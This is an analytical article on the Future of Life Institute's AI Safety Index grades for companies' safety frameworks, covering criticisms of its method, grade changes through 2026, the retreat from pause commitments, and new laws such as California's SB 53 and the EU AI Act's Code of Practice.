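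The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself objects that its standards are Western, partly because of Chinese regulation. A regulation from August 2023 requires most generative AI services for the public in China to pass a security assessment supervised by the government. The Index also rewards sharing information, which is less common in Chinese companies, and FLI warns that language barriers may have affected its research.

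The assessment gives Chinese companies a good reason to write fewer rules of their own about ordinary harms. That reason is much weaker for catastrophic harms, as FLI's own notes for the reviewers show. The draft national standard that companies use to prepare for the assessment lists 29 security risks. A version from February 2024 mentioned the risks of the most advanced models, but the version current during the 2025 grading did not. Chinese regulation was therefore not a substitute for a safety framework, and an F for having no framework reflected a real gap, even if the company had broken no local norm.

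Another objection is that several prominent reviewers already shared FLI's concerns about advanced AI. Axios pointed this out in July 2026, naming Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, all of whom had also sat on the Summer 2025 panel. FLI advises readers to treat the Index as "one input among many".

FLI's choice of reviewers without conflicts of interest only partly addresses concerns about bias, since a reviewer with no financial stake can still have strong opinions. Whether a framework deserves "moderate" or "low" confidence depends heavily on how dangerous the reviewer thinks AI is, so a panel less worried about AI might well have given higher grades. It would have had less room to disagree that Meta's framework contains no numerical thresholds, or that Zhipu AI had not published a framework. The order of the companies is also less exposed to this bias than the grades, because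 a pessimist will tend to mark every company down.

Mistral, a French company that FLI first graded in a later edition, made a different complaint in July 2026. It told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, meaning companies that let others download and run their models. Mistral's customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and can add the safety controls they need. The company also argued that it is risky for a few firms to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are "the check on that concentration of power".

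Axios reported no reply from FLI, but the Summer 2025 panel had already taken the opposite view of open weights. It criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for releasing theirs, because malicious users can strip out a model's protections by training it further. Mistral's argument does not deal with this. A responsible business may well add controls, but a terrorist group will not. (The panel did acknowledge one advantage of open weights, which is that people can run the models privately.)

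In the Safety Frameworks domain, Mistral's complaint has some basis. SaferAI gives credit for measures that control access to a model, and a company that publishes its weights gives up most of that control. It also cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a promise to withdraw a dangerous one means little. But these measures made up only about 4% of SaferAI's total in 2025. Meta scored 0% for them, and so did Google DeepMind and xAI, which kept the weights of their leading models private. Meta, which released its weights, also had the highest scores for identifying and analysing risk. An open-weight developer can still decide in advance which models would be too dangerous to release, and that decision matters more for it because it can't undo a release.

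## How the grades changed from December 2024, and what followed

The first edition of the Index graded six companies, and none of them did well in Safety Frameworks. Anthropic came first with a D+. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gives the scores behind the letters, which allows a comparison with Summer 2025:

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Change in grade steps | Change in score |
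|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.67) | C (2.15) | +2 | +0.48 |
| OpenAI | D- (0.90) | C (2.0) | +4 | +1.10 |
| Google DeepMind | D- (0.80) | D+ (1.5) | +2 | +0.70 |
| xAI | F (0.35) | D+ (1.5) | +3 | +1.15 |
| Meta | F (0.35) | D+ (1.5) | +3 | +1.15 |
| Zhipu AI | F (0.35) | F (0) | 0 | -0.35 |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0) | – | – |

OpenAI rose most, by four grade steps. By score, Meta and xAI gained slightly more, but FLI's rounding hides this.

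### What the companies published in between

When the first edition came out on 11 December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted another 13 companies that intended to publish one by February 2025. The Seoul deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February.

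- Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit.
- Google DeepMind replaced its framework of May 2024 with version 2.0 on 4 February.
- xAI had only a draft, and the copy that the panel graded is dated 20 February, nine days after the summit ended.
- Anthropic made small revisions on 31 March and 14 May to its policy of October 2024.
- OpenAI replaced its framework of December 2023, which it still called a beta, with version 2 on 15 April.
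- Zhipu AI published nothing.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta therefore met the deadline, as did OpenAI if its beta counts. Zhipu AI missed it, and xAI met it only if its draft counts. It published a finished framework on 20 August 2025, about three months later than it had promised and too late for the Summer 2025 grades.

The new documents explain some of the rise. In December 2024, reviewers complained that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks lacked the detail outsiders needed to judge how well they would work. FLI's staff had found nothing in DeepMind's first version about internal arrangements for carrying it out. Version 2.0 did better, and SaferAI gave it 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk.

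OpenAI's new version was a more mixed improvement. The Future of Life Institute credited it with "a more robust risk management approach", but OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked and dropped its workstream for finding unknown risks. The earlier version had also promised independent audits of test results, at intervals set by the company's own safety advisers. It is hard to see how these changes justify a rise of four grade steps.

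### How much of the rise was real

The grades for Meta and xAI changed mainly because the panel had no document from either company to grade in December 2024 and had one from each in Summer 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks both times, so a change of method or reviewers could have raised their grades even if the documents had stayed the same.

The grading scale became more lenient. In December 2024, a C meant that the framework "will probably protect society from unacceptable levels of risk" and that some outside oversight encouraged the company to follow it. A B required robust outside oversight. FLI dropped both oversight conditions for Summer 2025, when a C required only moderate confidence that the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

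The Summer 2025 panel still considered the lack of outside oversight a fundamental weakness, so reviewers who applied the old scale strictly would have struggled to give any company a C. They might have counted Anthropic's annual outside review of its procedures, but Anthropic had already promised that review in the version of its framework that got a D+.

FLI also changed the criteria for the lowest grades. In December 2024, a framework still in development could earn a D, while in Summer 2025, having no framework meant an F. The December 2024 scores of 0.35 suggest that some reviewers gave credit for plans, since an even split between D- and F would average 0.35. Zhipu AI's fall from 0.35 to 0 may therefore reflect the new rule rather than a lower opinion of the company.

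The evidence changed as well. In December 2024, FLI's staff summarised and quoted the three frameworks side by side under eight headings:

- risk domains
- risk thresholds
- model evaluations
- decision making
- risk mitigations
- conditional pauses
- adherence, meaning internal arrangements for carrying out the framework
- assurance, meaning the involvement of outsiders in overseeing it

In 2025, SaferAI's 66 criteria replaced the eight earlier headings, and conditional pauses went from being one of those headings to a single criterion. That would have helped any company with a weak pause clause. But SaferAI's totals were so low that they may have pulled grades down, since a reviewer who sees a total of 36% is unlikely to think of a C.

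The reviewers' complaints hardly changed. Both reports state, in the same words, that no framework "sufficiently defined specifics around conditional pauses". In both, reviewers also called for outside oversight. In December 2024, one reviewer wanted the conditions for a pause to take account of outside events and expert opinion, and another wanted clearer thresholds and a more precise description of catastrophic events.

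Anthropic's score rose by 0.48 although its framework changed little, which provides a rough test of how much the method mattered. The rules on repeating tests, temporary measures before a pause and outside review stayed essentially the same, and the May 2025 revision even narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security measures had to stop.

If the change of method and reviewers added the same 0.48 to every score, it would account for all of Anthropic's rise, about two thirds of Google DeepMind's and a little under half of OpenAI's. This is only an estimate. Anthropic first put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025, which may have given reviewers more confidence in a framework whose text had barely changed. Some reviewers may also have raised their opinion of OpenAI for reasons unrelated to the scale.

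Changes in the panel probably mattered less, unless very few people graded the domain. Five of the six Summer 2025 reviewers had also sat on the first panel. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was new, and Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh did not return. If six people graded the domain both times, replacing one with someone who graded a full letter higher would raise each score by only 0.17 points. With two graders, it would raise each score by 0.5. FLI said that at least four people graded every domain in December 2024, but gave no minimum for Summer 2025.

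### The next two editions

FLI published a third edition in December 2025 and a fourth in July 2026. By then Zhipu AI was calling itself Z.ai. The Winter 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and the later ones from the full report on the fourth edition:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
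| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel for Winter 2025, which brought it to eight reviewers. By Summer 2026, Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left and Robert Trager of Oxford had joined.

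Google DeepMind's grade rose the most in Winter 2025, from D+ to C+. In September, it had published version 3.0 of its framework, which added harmful manipulation to the risks covered. SaferAI's total for DeepMind barely changed between June and December, so the panel saw an improvement that SaferAI's criteria did not capture.

xAI's finished framework made no difference to its grade. The Future of Life Institute listed the publication as progress, but xAI stayed at D+ and then fell to D. Reviewers of the fourth edition found that xAI had not defined who makes decisions under the framework, which left its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Meta went the other way. They praised its threat modelling, although they found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

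The D- grades for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are odd, because neither company had published a framework, which is what the domain is supposed to assess. Under the Summer 2025 scale, both would have had to get an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers gave them a little credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. Z.ai's grade has thus risen from F to D-.

Anthropic's B- is the highest grade any company has received in this domain. Reviewers judged its framework the most detailed and liked its provisions for outside review. One also wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

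### The retreat from promises to pause

The fourth edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The companies' frameworks mostly support this finding, but some of the changes are larger or older than others.

Anthropic made the clearest break from its earlier policy on 24 February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if the required security was not ready. Anthropic also turned some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights at RAND Security Level 4, into recommendations for the whole industry.

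TIME reported that under the new version, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is much weaker than the old rule, because a company can almost always dispute whether it is in the lead.

Anthropic cites competition as its reason, arguing in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

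This argument has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise was only going to matter when it was hard to keep. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed in 2024, also contain no exception for competition.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but it also means that outsiders had credited the company with a firmer promise than it had made.

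Anthropic did add things in exchange. GovAI says that it kept all its existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' safeguards where these are more effective and cost about the same. It also introduced two kinds of document:

- Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and go further than its earlier reports on new models
- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists detailed but non-binding safety goals

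Although these documents give outsiders more to read, and some of the Risk Reports will go to external reviewers, they do not replace a duty to stop.

A reviewer objected that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust requirements in response to what competitors do. That clause first appeared in version 2, in April 2025, so it was already in the text for which the panel gave OpenAI a C. It applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that its own restrictions would then do little to reduce the total danger. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

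Under its simpler old framework, OpenAI could deploy only models with a "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those with a "high" risk or lower. Version 2 still requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it is fair to say that OpenAI weakened its promise but did not drop it.

Google DeepMind never made a very firm promise to pause. Its first framework said that, if safeguards were not ready in time, it would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", which already gave it an alternative to pausing. Reviewers in 2026 considered even that commitment effectively void. DeepMind's framework describes its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, which protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic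 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of both DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators becoming involved.

The case against Meta is the hardest to assess. Its promise to stop had been the firmest of the five in 2025. In its summary of the reviewers' findings, FLI says that Meta backslid but does not describe the change or give Meta's reason for it. In its list of improvements for each company, FLI told Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta or OpenAI, to reverse their retreat on pauses.

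Anthropic has not followed the advice so far. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still includes the appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The companies have started to support a different kind of pause, in which the leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would stop together under terms that everyone can verify. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause the most advanced development, and DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support such a pause too. FLI objects that the proposals leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

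Unlike a pause by one company, a joint pause would solve the problem of competition. But no company would have to act until all the others agreed, so each can support the idea while continuing its work. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, welcomed the chief executives' "gestures" but said the executives were still not telling people how urgent the danger was.

### What the law now requires

In Summer 2025, no law in the United States required a company to have a safety framework. California introduced such a requirement with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

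Such a developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework has to explain:

- how the developer sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- how it reduces the risks and checks whether its measures work
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects model weights
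- how its internal governance makes sure that staff follow the framework

The developer must also follow what it has published, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This addresses the panel's 2025 complaint that companies had no reliable way to enforce their promises, although $1 million is small for a company that earns billions.

SB 53 does not set a limit on acceptable risk or require companies to promise to pause. A company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. This allowed Anthropic to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect. The law may encourage vaguer frameworks, because companies can now be penalized for breaking their promises, and precise promises are easier to break.

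Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, a week before the Summer 2025 grades came out.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and define in advance which levels of risk are acceptable. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is a conditional pause, and it applies even if the company's rivals carry on. The main weakness is that the company sets the criteria itself, though the AI Office can challenge them. The company also doesn't have to publish more than a summary of its framework, and must publish that only where it is necessary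 to assess or reduce the risks.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that is a far stronger incentive than California's penalty.

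More American states are following California. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the fourth edition of the Index points to the independent audits required by Illinois's SB 315. Audits would provide something reviewers have asked for since the first edition. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* notes that President Trump also issued an executive order in December aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the federal government can challenge such laws in court and Congress could override them.
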